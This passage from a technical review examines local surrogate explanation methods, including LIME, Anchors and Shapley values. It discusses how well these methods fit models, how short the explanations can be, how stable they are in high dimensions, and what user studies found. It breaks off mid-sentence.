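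Collinear features impose another limit, even when there are only a few of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear. In its example, a lender retrains a model 20 times, and Shapley values rank income first in about half the runs and the debt-to-income ratio first in the rest. This happens because models that predict almost equally well can rely on either feature.

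### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model for the answer. To check whether a feature affects the output, a user can try random values near the input and see whether the output ever changes by more than some threshold $\varepsilon$. If the model's output cannot change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, $n$ queries within a range $\delta$ detect a real effect with probability at least

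$$1 - \Bigl(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n,$$

and they never report an effect that is not there. For a threshold of 0.01, a range of 0.05 and $L = 1$, five queries are enough for a probability above 90 per cent.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features a question concerns at once. They estimate that ten features require roughly 20,000 queries with the same settings, which matches a chance of $0.4^{10}$ that a single query finds the effect. At that rate, 20 features would take about 200 million queries.

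Dimension matters here, but only for the joint question. Testing each of 100 features separately takes about 500 queries at the same probability per feature. Such a test would miss redundant features, because changing only one of them has no effect. The guarantee also has to cover every model that satisfies the limit $L$, and a method that exploits a model's structure may need far fewer queries.

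### Surrogates with curves and splits

A surrogate can also be richer than a weighted sum. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) proposes HF-LIME, which fits multivariate adaptive regression splines. These are sums of hinge functions such as $\max(0, x_j - t)$, which are flat up to a threshold $t$ and then rise linearly. Several hinges together can approximate a curve, and products of hinges can represent interactions between features. HF-LIME also samples locally, as GLIME does.

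Shrestha and colleagues compared HF-LIME with LIME and with LEMON, which uses the same local sampling as HF-LIME but fits a linear surrogate. They used five tables with 9 to 32 features, three types of black-box model and six kernel widths, and measured each surrogate's error on 50,000 samples from the neighbourhood. On average, LEMON's error was 47 per cent lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65 per cent lower. Better sampling alone therefore achieved nearly three quarters of HF-LIME's improvement over LIME. HF-LIME's error was 32 per cent lower than LEMON's, which is a better measure of what the splines add.

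The comparison with LIME also makes LEMON and HF-LIME look better than they are. The black-box outputs are probabilities, so a constant guess of 0.5 can never be off by more than 0.5. On the breast cancer data with a neural network, LIME's error at the default width was 0.985, much worse than that guess. In the same test, LEMON's error was 0.228 and HF-LIME's was 0.287. When the width was 4.0 instead of this dataset's default of 4.2, the order reversed, with LEMON at 0.292 and HF-LIME at 0.219. Such a large change between nearly identical settings suggests that single comparisons are noisy.

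Decision trees are another option. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, fit an ordinary tree to the perturbed inputs, convert it into a small neural network with gradual instead of abrupt splits, and fine-tune that network. They explained neural networks with four hidden layers on eight data sets. The table gives the $R^2$ of each surrogate, including a linear one with GLIME's local sampling:

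| Data set | Features | Linear (LIME) | Linear (GLIME) | Decision tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 0.554 | 0.640 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| California Housing | 8 | 0.297 | 0.465 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.886 | 0.907 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Wine | 13 | 0.321 | 0.420 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.527 | 0.825 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Forest cover | 54 | 0.362 | 0.590 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
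| Handwritten digits | 64 | 0.243 | 0.510 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Ames Housing | 80 | 0.865 | 0.913 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The linear surrogate fits poorly on California Housing, which has 8 features, and well on Ames Housing, which has 80, so its fit does not track the number of features. Both datasets involve predicting house prices, but the trained networks evidently behave very differently around the explained inputs.

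Trees can represent some rules that weighted sums cannot, but they are inefficient at representing sums. A tree needs ten splits for a rule that requires ten on/off features to be present, while a weighted sum explains 1 per cent of that rule's variance. However, a tree can need 1,024 leaves to represent a sum of ten on/off features with different weights, which a linear surrogate represents with ten numbers. This may be why both kinds of tree do worse than the linear surrogates on Ames Housing. On the four tables with 30 or more features, the neural tree beats linear GLIME by at most 0.07 and does worse on two of them.

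Explanations from more flexible surrogates also vary more between runs. On the digits, the average cosine similarity between explanations of the same input was 0.980 for the linear surrogate and 0.816 for the neural tree. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that this variation may help uncover more faithful explanations. But a user who sees only one run cannot tell a more faithful explanation from sampling noise.

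They also varied the depth of the black-box network and reported that the linear surrogate's $R^2$ often fell below 0.2 with three or more hidden layers. A general effect of depth fits poorly with their main results, where the networks had four hidden layers and the linear surrogate's $R^2$ never fell below 0.24. Extra layers allow a network to be less linear around an input, but training does not always produce a less linear network.

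### Learned groups of features

You and colleagues turned their theorem about groups into a method, also called Sum-of-Parts. A trained component selects up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the image patches or words. An existing network makes a prediction from each group with everything else blanked out. A second trained component assigns a weight to each group, and the final prediction is the weighted sum of the group predictions. Groups can overlap and differ from input to input.

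The weights are exact because the sum is the prediction. However, they explain a new model that is less accurate than the original. On ImageNet-S, a set of labelled photographs, the original network's error rate was 9.7 per cent and that of Sum-of-Parts was 26.7 per cent. Predictors that You et al. built to see only the 20 per cent of features ranked highest by LIME or Shapley values had error rates of 32.7 and 30.6 per cent respectively. On a reading-comprehension task, Sum-of-Parts lost less accuracy, with an error rate of 36.6 per cent against 31.8 per cent for the original.

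A method that learns its groups could also encode an image's label in its choice of groups. To test this, You et al. trained a separate network to guess the label from the shapes of the selected groups alone. With groups from their own method, the network's accuracy was 0.1 per cent, no better than chance. With groups from some competing methods, it exceeded 10 per cent.

The explanation does not describe how the original network combines features within a group. A weight of 0.4 on a group of 40 patches shows how much the group's prediction counts, but not which patches matter or how they interact. Smaller groups would give more detail about each patch, but they could miss interactions that span several groups, and having more groups would make the explanation longer.

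## Keeping the explanation short enough to read

A surrogate with a weight for each of 100 features can fit a model well and still be too long to use. Most methods therefore show a handful of features and drop the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME's cap $K$ on the number of features could be as large as the reader can handle. Dropping features lowers fidelity by an amount that depends on how evenly the model relies on its features, and only indirectly on how many there are.

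### Ways to shorten a surrogate

There are 252 ways to choose five features out of ten, but about 75 million ways to choose five out of 100. Forward selection avoids checking them all. It starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the fit. Choosing five out of 100 this way takes 490 regressions.

The lasso adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the coefficients. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, the penalty moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount, and features whose coefficients reach zero are dropped. With a shift of 0.8, coefficients of 3, 1 and 0.5 become 2.2, 0.2 and 0. LIME's original procedure then refits the two remaining features by least squares, which restores their coefficients to 3 and 1.

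A simpler method fits all the features and keeps the $K$ largest coefficients. By default, the public LIME software uses forward selection for explanations of up to six features and this simpler method for longer ones. Given enough samples, all three methods find the features with the largest effects if the sampler alters every feature independently and at the same rate.

Grouping features before the fit shortens the explanation, as when LIME merges pixels into regions. If a model adds up 100 equal effects, five groups of 20 features reproduce it exactly, as long as the sampler switches each group on or off as a unit. However, a group's weight is the sum of its members' effects, so a group of two features with effects of 1 and −1 gets a weight of 0. Some causes also don't correspond to any region. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as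 retro, a classification that the presence or absence of regions cannot explain.

### How much five features can carry

Suppose a model adds up the effects $a_j$ of $d$ on/off features, and the sampler keeps each feature independently with probability 1/2. Each feature then contributes $a_j^2/4$ to the variance of the output. If the features are numbered from the largest effect to the smallest, a surrogate limited to five features explains the share

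$$R^2 = \frac{a_1^2 + \dots + a_5^2}{a_1^2 + \dots + a_d^2}.$$

The result depends on how quickly the effects fall:

| Size of the $j$-th largest effect | 10 features | 100 features | 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| all equal | 50% | 5% | 0.05% |
| $1/\sqrt{j}$ | 78% | 44% | 23% |
| $1/j$ | 94% | 90% | 89% |

If all $d$ features have equal effects, five of them explain $5/d$ of the variance. If the effects fall as $1/j$, the five largest explain about 89 per cent, however many other features there are. Limiting an explanation to a fixed number of features is therefore a serious restriction in high dimension only if many features have effects of similar size.

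When all 100 features have equal effects, the list is also arbitrary. Any five features fit equally well, so sampling noise determines which ones appear, and two runs have an average of 0.25 features in common.

A surrogate can explain a high share of the variance and still leave out much of the prediction. In the $1/j$ example with 100 features, the output for the explained input is the sum of all the effects, 5.19. The five largest effects, which the surrogate keeps, add up to 2.28, or 44 per cent. Its intercept adds half of the rest, because the perturbed copies keep, on average, half of the features it omits. The surrogate therefore outputs 3.74 for the explained input, an error of 1.45, while its typical error on the perturbed copies is only 0.21.

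The error is largest at the explained input, where all the omitted features are present and their errors add up. On a random copy, some omitted features are present and others absent, so the errors largely cancel. If the omitted features have equal effects, the error at the explained input is $\sqrt{d-5}$ times the typical error, or about 2 times with 10 features and 10 times with 100. The error would be smaller if some of the omitted effects had opposite signs.

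### Related features compete for places

The choice of features also becomes arbitrary if the samples preserve relations between them. Suppose ten features form five pairs of identical features, and the model uses one feature from each pair. A five-feature surrogate can fit the model perfectly by including either member of each pair, so 32 lists fit equally well, but only one contains exactly the features the model uses. Two lists drawn at random share 2.5 features on average.

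If two features are closely correlated but not identical and the explanation lists only one, that feature's weight includes some of the other's effect. For two features with equal variance, effects of 1 each and a correlation of 0.9, a surrogate that keeps only one gives it a weight of 1.9. A reader would conclude that the other feature hardly matters.

The method of shortening can also determine whether a whole group of related features appears. Suppose three identical columns have a combined effect of 1.5, and five unrelated columns with the same variance have effects of 0.6 each. Ridge regression splits the 1.5 into three weights of 0.5, so keeping the five largest weights drops all three identical columns. Forward selection picks one of the identical columns first and gives it the full 1.5. LIME's default sampler for tables avoids these ambiguities by altering columns independently, but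 this produces the impossible inputs described earlier.

### A short list that misses the prediction

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, measured how far LIME's surrogate is from the black-box model at the explained input. They trained neural networks on 16 tables, converting each table's columns into between 12 and 1,652 yes/no features. For each table, they explained ten predictions with at most five non-zero coefficients and 5,000 perturbed inputs. The networks' outputs ranged from −1 to 1.

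LIME's surrogate differed from the model's prediction in all 160 cases. The average gap ranged from 0.026 on a table of medical charges with 12 features to 0.783 on Nomao, which has 149 features. In 7 of the 80 classification tasks, the gap exceeded 1. Since the two classes have the values −1 and 1, a surrogate that falls short of the prediction by more than 1 is on the other class's side of zero.

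Koriche and colleagues propose two methods that require the surrogate to match the model's prediction exactly, a condition they call anchoring. Both minimise the average squared error while meeting this condition and using at most $k$ non-zero coefficients. One uses an exact solver, and the other alternates between improving the fit and cutting the number of non-zero coefficients back to $k$.

They judge the results by relevance error. For a surrogate with weights $w$, this is

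$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\tfrac14\bigl(f(z)-f(x)\bigr)^2 \,\Big|\, w\cdot z = w\cdot x\Bigr].$$

For a classifier, it is the probability that a perturbed input gets a different label from the explained input even though the surrogate gives both the same score. The table shows some of the results, with fidelity error meaning a quarter of the average squared difference between surrogate and model:

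| Data set | Yes/no features | Fidelity error, exact solver | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, exact solver | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical charges | 12 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Credit approval | 17 | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| California Housing | 32 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Nomao | 149 | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| Communities and crime | 367 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
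| Musk (molecules) | 644 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.102 | 0.133 |
| Cancer drug response | 1,652 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

LIME often has the lower fidelity error because its output does not have to match the model's prediction. Across the 160 tasks, this advantage had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between LIME's output and the prediction. But LIME's relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 data sets and equal on the other.

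Koriche and colleagues say that dimension does not cause this link between the gap and LIME's advantage, since the link appears at every scale. They also report that the largest gaps occur on high-dimensional data sets, where it is hardest to match the model with five coefficients. LIME's average advantage in fidelity was about 9 per cent on the ten data sets with fewer than 70 features and 26 per cent on the six with 149 or more. So dimension is not needed to produce a gap, but it probably makes the gap larger when the list's length is fixed, as in the $1/j$ example. It cannot be the only influence, because the largest average gap occurred with 149 features, not 1,652.

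For the anchored methods, the relevance error is at most $(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$ times the overall fidelity error, where $k$ is the number of selected features. This bound does not depend on $d$, and the factor is 4.8 for $k=5$ and $\sigma=1$. The bound holds because an anchored surrogate outputs $f(x)$ on every input that it scores the same as the explained input, so its fidelity error on those inputs is the relevance error. Those inputs include every copy that keeps all $k$ selected features. The sampler keeps each feature's value with probability $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})$, which is 73 per cent for $\sigma = 1$, so it produces such a copy with probability $(1+e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$. LIME has no such guarantee, and on the data set with 1,652 features its relevance error was 5.2 times its fidelity error.

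However, anchoring itself does not lower the relevance error. Adding a constant to LIME's surrogate would close the gap but leave the relevance error unchanged, because the same inputs would still share a score. LIME's higher relevance error must come from the features and weights it selects. More samples did not help either. On four data sets, the anchored methods had a lower relevance error with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000.

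The number of samples needed to find a good short list grows slowly with the number of features. For $k = 5$, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the paper's worst-case bound requires 2.9 million samples for 100 features and 5.3 million for 10,000. Proving that a list is the best one is much harder. Within two minutes per task, the exact solver proved this for every task with up to 69 features, but for only 2 of 60 tasks with 149 or more. The approximate method took less than 0.15 seconds at every size and matched the solver's fidelity error to three decimal places on 12 of the 16 data sets.

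These tests also use unrealistic inputs. A numerical column becomes four yes/no features, one per range of values, and the sampler flips each of them independently. In a copy, a house's age can therefore fall in two ranges at once or in none. At $\sigma = 1$, a column ends up in exactly one range in about 40 per cent of copies. For California Housing, which has eight such columns, fewer than one copy in a thousand describes a possible house. The low relevance errors were therefore measured almost entirely on impossible houses. Five coefficients can also refer to fewer than five columns, as Koriche and colleagues acknowledge.

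### Rules that grow until they are reliable

Instead of fixing the length and accepting whatever fidelity results, a method can fix the reliability and let the length vary. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain a prediction with an if-then rule, such as "if the review contains *not* and *bad*, the model predicts positive". (An anchor in this sense is a rule, unrelated to the anchoring condition above.) Two quantities describe a rule $A$ that the explained input satisfies:

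$$\text{precision}(A) = P\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A\bigr), \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = P(z \text{ satisfies } A).$$

A rule's precision is how often perturbed inputs that satisfy it get the same prediction as the explained input. Its coverage is the share of all perturbed inputs that satisfy it. *MAnchors* (2025) defines the goal as finding the rule with the largest coverage among those that meet a precision threshold with high probability. Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold at 95 per cent.

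The search starts with an empty rule. In each round, it adds every possible single condition to each current candidate and estimates the precision of the resulting rules by querying the model. A sampling algorithm focuses the queries on the rules that are hardest to tell apart. The search keeps the ten best rules for the next round and, at the end, returns the rule with the largest coverage among those that meet the precision threshold.

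*Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) explains that calculating coverage for text can take a lot of computation, so the default code looks for the shortest rule instead. An earlier version of the method, in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), also minimised length, as a measure of the reader's effort.

A rule can express the interactions that defeat a weighted sum. If a model outputs 1 only when three particular features are present, the rule has three conditions and perfect precision, whether the input has ten features or ten thousand. Rules do badly when many features each contribute a little. Consider a model that outputs 1 if more than half of its $d$ features are present, and an input that contains them all. If the sampler keeps each remaining feature with probability 1/2, a precision of 95 per cent requires:

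| Features | Conditions in the rule | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 3% |
| 101 | 16 | 0.0015% |
| 1,001 | 51 | $4 \times 10^{-14}$% |

The rule's length grows roughly as $1.6\sqrt d$. When this model has 101 features, a five-feature weighted sum explains only about 3 per cent of its variance. Neither a short list nor a short rule is adequate when so many features contribute equally.

A rule can grow until it fixes every feature, at which point it always has perfect precision. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from census data in which the model gave a 57 per cent probability that a person earned more than $50,000. The rule needed nine of twelve possible conditions because almost any change to the person's record flipped the prediction. They suggest that a LIME explanation may be preferable near a decision boundary.

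On three tabular datasets, the average coverage of their rules ranged from 1.1 to 28.6 per cent. On each dataset, coverage was highest for logistic regression, lower for boosted trees and lowest for a neural network. All three models used the same features, so the number of features cannot explain these differences. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) similarly found that Anchors could produce rules with relatively high coverage for single decision trees and random forests, but not for LightGBM, a more complex tree model.

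Coverage and precision both depend on the sampler. For tables, Anchors fixes the features in the rule and copies all the others from a single real row, which preserves the relations among the copied features. For images, it pastes a different picture over the regions outside the rule, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that the results are quite unrealistic.

### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

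In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) describe choosing a surrogate explanation as a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage, which is the size of the region the surrogate describes. A user can fix any one of the three and examine how the other two vary. At the same complexity, a smaller region usually allows higher fidelity, but the explanation then applies to fewer cases.

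They drew 2,000 points uniformly from a ball around the explained input and varied its radius. On a two-feature data set, the surrogate became more accurate as the radius shrank, and one of its two coefficients changed sign. On a data set of diabetes patients, they fitted lasso surrogates with different penalties. Smaller balls generally allowed higher accuracy and, when the penalty was strong, also fewer non-zero coefficients.

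Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend that users look at a range of radii instead of searching for a single correct one. This helps detect a coefficient whose sign depends on the radius, but it replaces one short explanation with several.

More features make the radius harder to interpret. In a ten-dimensional ball, only one point in 1,024 lies within half the radius of the centre, or about two of the 2,000 points. With 100 dimensions, practically none do. Poyiadzi and colleagues note that high-dimensional tasks would need more points than the fixed number they used.

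### What readers do with shorter explanations

The usual justification for limiting an explanation to about five features comes from psychology. Koriche and colleagues cite the classic estimate that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and later work that puts the limit at four or five when the items interact. They also cite 2019 experiments by Lage and colleagues in support of concise explanations. But remembering a list is different from using it to judge a model, and experiments on judging models give mixed results.

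Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups of roughly equal size. Four groups saw a model that used either two or eight features and was shown either with its coefficients or as a black box. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and all the models gave the same rounded predictions, so only the presentation differed between the four groups with a model.

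People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely, even though the model was more accurate than they were. Showing coefficients also made people worse at correcting the model's large errors on two unusual apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms. In the fourth experiment, this effect essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartments were unusual. The researchers suspect information overload. In a later, unplanned analysis, the group that saw all eight coefficients did worst at predicting the model's output, following its advice and estimating prices. These coefficients were the model itself, so an unfaithful surrogate could not have caused the difficulties.

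In a different task, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) found no evidence that length matters (*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*). They showed 796 participants explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate. Each participant made ten comparisons, with explanations that listed 1 to 19 features. Some participants unknowingly received random numbers instead of real attributions.

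The estimated effect of the number of features on the log-odds of a correct answer was 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.03 to 0.06. If this is the effect of each additional feature, going from 1 to 19 features could multiply the odds by anything from 0.6 to 2.9, so the study does not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The task also left little room for length to affect accuracy. Participants chose correctly 54.8 per cent of the time with random numbers, 50.9 and 54.2 per cent with two kinds of linear model, and 61.6 per cent with Shapley values. Dinu and colleagues conclude that predicting a model's output may be a poor proxy for understanding it.

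The form of an explanation can matter even when its length is similar. In the user study for Anchors, 26 students saw LIME explanations with at most five terms or rules with one to five conditions. They then predicted the model's output for new cases and could answer "I don't know". After one explanation, the results were:

| Task | Cases answered, LIME | Correct when answered, LIME | Cases answered, Anchors | Correct when answered, Anchors |
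|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 89% | 68% | 43% | 100% |
| Reoffending | 55% | 98% | 25% | 98% |
| Questions about image 1 | 72% | 58% | 32% | 93% |
| Questions about image 2 | 54% | 76% | 27% | 99% |

Students were also faster with rules, taking 13 seconds per income prediction compared with 28.5 with LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues emphasise accuracy on the cases students answered, but the result is less one-sided when unanswered cases are counted too. On the income task, students with LIME answered roughly 61 per cent of all cases correctly and 28 per cent wrongly, while students with a rule answered 43 per cent correctly and none wrongly. Rules are preferable if a wrong belief about the model would be harmful, but they left most cases unanswered.

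Confalonieri and colleagues argue that explanations should be selective, because people do not expect to hear every cause of an event. They want the selection to suit the reader, so a doctor would get more technical detail about a diagnosis than a patient. But they cite a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues on how explanations affect people's understanding of a system. It found that completeness (how much of the system an explanation covers) mattered more than soundness (whether what it includes is true), and that oversimplified explanations reduced trust. An explanation that gives five correct weights out of 100 equal ones is sound but very incomplete.

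A short explanation can still show how much it leaves out. Koriche and colleagues point out that the $k$ largest Shapley values alone no longer add up to the prediction minus the baseline. Adding one line for the combined effect of all the other features restores the total, and the SHAP library's waterfall plot includes such a line. In the $1/j$ example with 100 features, the explanation would list five features that together contribute 2.28, plus a sixth line for the other 95, which together contribute 2.90.

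## Whether similar inputs get similar explanations

When an explanation lists only five features, a feature that ranks fifth for one input can rank sixth for a nearly identical one and drop off the list. Explanations that list every feature can also differ sharply between neighbouring inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that a local explanation should stay roughly constant around the input it describes. Otherwise, a user cannot apply the surrogate to nearby cases.

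To measure stability, they compare how far the explanation moves with how far the input moves. If $e(x)$ is the list of attributions for an input $x$, the local Lipschitz estimate is

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

For the product $x_1x_2$, the tangent surrogate's attributions are $(x_2, x_1)$. At $(2, 1)$ they are $(1, 2)$, and at $(2.1, 1.1)$ they are $(1.1, 2.1)$. The input and the explanation both move by 0.14, so the ratio of the explanation's change to the input's change is 1, as it is for every other pair of points. For a linear model, the tangent is the same everywhere, so the ratio is 0.

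Finding the worst neighbour requires a search, and each step requires a complete new explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the ratios found so far and uses it to choose the next point to try. They allowed 200 steps for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, they compared each input only with test cases within a distance of 0.1. This version needs less computation but is weaker, because it can only find neighbours that are already in the data.

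### The experiments

Explanations can be unstable even with only two input features. In the simplest test, which used two, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points and often contradicted each other.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola then trained random forests on standard tables from a public repository. They searched a table of Boston house prices and found two almost identical inputs with considerably different explanations. A forest's output jumps at its thresholds, so some of these differences in explanation may correctly reflect the model.

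For COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending, they explained a logistic regression and compared about 600 test cases with one another. The worst pair they found was again two similar people with different explanations. However, if the yes/no columns are coded as 0 and 1, a distance limit of 0.1 admits only pairs that match on all of them, so the test covers few kinds of change.

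Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added slight random noise to an image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network's probability for the predicted digit barely changed, but the explanations changed considerably, in some cases dramatically. In a worst-case search on 100 digits, LIME was the most sensitive method. They attribute this to its short lists of super-pixels, which are regions of the image. When a region enters the list, all its pixels gain importance at once. If 50 pixels each gain 0.1, the explanation moves by 0.71 in Euclidean distance, compared with 0.1 for a single pixel.

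The search was too slow to run on more than a few photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. In one example, an image network gave the label "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 for the original photograph and 0.7307 for an altered copy that looked almost the same. But the two saliency maps, which show how strongly the output responds to each pixel, were very different. A saliency map uses no surrogate or random sampling, so this difference comes from the slopes of the network itself.

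Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that LIME and similar methods are less stable than gradient-based methods. The ratio is a poor basis for that comparison because it depends on what an attribution measures. For the model $f(x) = 3x$, the gradient is 3 everywhere, so its ratio is 0. The Shapley value is 3 times the difference between $x$ and its average, so its ratio is 3, although both attributions are correct. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) prefer a stability score between 0 and 1, which allows comparisons between methods and data sets.

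LIME's ratio can also include run-to-run variation. If random sampling makes two runs on the same input differ by 0.05, comparing two inputs that are 0.01 apart would give a ratio of about 5, even if their underlying explanations were identical. A second paper by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), used only 100 samples per explanation for LIME and SHAP by default, so this noise could have been substantial.

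### The ratio in high dimensions

The second paper also states that high-dimensional inputs make explanations based on raw features, such as pixels, even less stable. Neither paper tests this by changing only the number of features. The digit and table experiments differ in their data and networks as well as in dimension.

The ratio of explanation change to input change can grow simply because the input has more features. Suppose one feature moves by 0.1 and every attribution changes by 0.01. Using Euclidean distance, the ratio is 0.32 with 10 features and 2.8 with the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. If every feature moves by 0.1 instead, the ratio is 0.1 in both cases.

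The search region also grows with the number of features. For convenience, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola let each feature move by up to 0.1 instead of limiting the total distance. A random point in that region is typically 0.18 away from the input with 10 features and 1.6 away with 784. Because the ratio divides by this distance, a search among such points can miss an abrupt change close to the input.

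A short search also becomes less likely to try the direction in which the explanation changes fastest. The table compares the largest ratio with the typical (root-mean-square) ratio in a random direction. The explanation is the tangent surrogate, and the model is either a single product of two features or the sum of the products of all pairs:

| Features | One pair interacts, largest | One pair interacts, random direction | All pairs interact, largest | All pairs interact, random direction |
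|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.14 | 99 | 9.9 |
| 784 | 1 | 0.05 | 783 | 28 |

If only one pair of features interacts, adding more features doesn't change the true worst case but makes it harder to find. If all pairs interact, adding features makes the explanation less stable.

Bayesian optimisation is more efficient than a random search, but 40 steps are too few to try moving each of 784 pixels once. If one per cent of the region had an unusually high ratio, 40 random points would have a 67 per cent chance of missing it, and 200 points a 13 per cent chance. Apart from sampling noise, the published figures are therefore lower bounds on the true worst case, and probably looser for images than for tabular data.

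### Jumps at the edge of a bin

Tabular LIME can be unstable even for a linear model. Garreau and von Luxburg show that, apart from sampling noise, two inputs get the same explanation if their values fall in the same bin for every feature. If a feature's value crosses the edge of a bin, the explanation can change abruptly. They suggest this may cause the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola observed.

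In a model that adds up its features, with the values of each feature spread evenly between −10 and 10, the four default bins meet at −5, 0 and 5. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for linear models gives each feature an attribution of −10, −3.3, 3.3 or 10, depending on its bin. The model's slope in each feature is 1 everywhere, but a value of −0.1 gets an attribution of −3.3, and values of 0.1 and 4.9 both get 3.3.

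The next table shows what happens with more features. In the second and third columns, every feature moves up or down by 0.1. The last column gives the largest ratio that any move can produce for an input whose distance to the nearest edge is the median.

| Features | Chance that some feature changes bins | Typical ratio | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 8.2 | 30 |
| 100 | 78% | 8.2 | 290 |
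| 1,000 | practically 100% | 8.2 | 2,900 |

With more features, a small change to the input is more likely to change some part of the explanation. The typical ratio stays the same because the total distance moved also grows. The largest ratio grows in proportion to the number of features, because at least one feature is likely to lie very close to a bin edge. Instability measured by a worst-case test would therefore increase with the number of features, even though the model is linear and the bins cause all of the instability.

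Garreau and von Luxburg point out that users who care about a feature's exact value can choose thinner bins or none at all. With ten bins, each jump in this example shrinks from 6.7 to 2.2, but jumps occur at nine edges instead of three. Without bins, these jumps disappear.

Stable explanations within a bin can be misleading. If a model outputs 1 when a feature exceeds 2.5 and 0 otherwise, and a single bin covers both 2.4 and 2.6, inputs with those values get opposite predictions but identical explanations.

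### Smooth models and stability bounds

Without bins, LIME can have a stability guarantee that does not depend on dimension. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) studies C-LIME, a variant that adds Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$, as GLIME-Gauss does, and fits the linear model without a penalty. With unlimited samples, its attributions equal those of SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradient over the same noisy inputs. Nearby inputs have mostly overlapping neighbourhoods, so the average cannot change abruptly between them.

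If the length of the gradient never exceeds $G$, their theorem limits the stability ratio to $G/(2\sigma)$. The factor 1/2 is slightly too small. For $f(x) = |x|$, the gradient never exceeds 1 in size, yet the ratio reaches about $0.8/\sigma$ near zero. Replacing 1/2 with $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8$ gives a correct bound that is still independent of $d$.

That independence holds only if $G$ and $\sigma$ stay fixed as features are added. A model that adds up $d$ features has a gradient of length $\sqrt d$, so the bound grows with $d$ even though the model's explanation is the same for every input. Shrinking $\sigma$ to keep the total length of the noise constant also raises the bound by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

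The guarantee also assumes unlimited samples. Agarwal and colleagues give a bound on how many samples C-LIME needs to get close to its limit, and this bound grows as $d\ln d$, where $d$ is the number of features. At 95 per cent confidence, going from 10 features to 1,000 raises it about 190-fold if the other quantities stay fixed. SmoothGrad's bound grows only with $\ln d$, so it less than doubles over the same range, but SmoothGrad needs access to the model's gradients. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, a few hundred samples were enough for stable explanations, but the data had only 2, 11 and 15 features and the networks were small, so the experiments do not show how the methods behave in high dimensions.

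*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds for other methods. If the model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, including on inputs with missing features, exact Shapley values change by at most $2\sqrt d\,L$ per unit. The same bound applies to methods that remove one feature at a time.

The factor $\sqrt d$ matters more for some methods than for others. One example is a model that outputs the product of 100 features, all equal to 1, with missing features set to 0. Near that input, the output changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, so the bound is 200. Removing any one feature lowers the output to 0, so a method that measures the effect of each removal attributes the full output to every feature. All 100 attributions then change by as much as the output does, and the ratio is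 100. Shapley values divide the output equally among the features, and their ratio is only 1.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether smoother models have more stable explanations. They trained neural networks with a high, a low or no limit on how fast the output could change. They then measured how often two inputs had explanations that differed by less than a set multiple of the distance between them. The tighter the limit, the more stable the explanations were, but the strictest limit made the models much less accurate:

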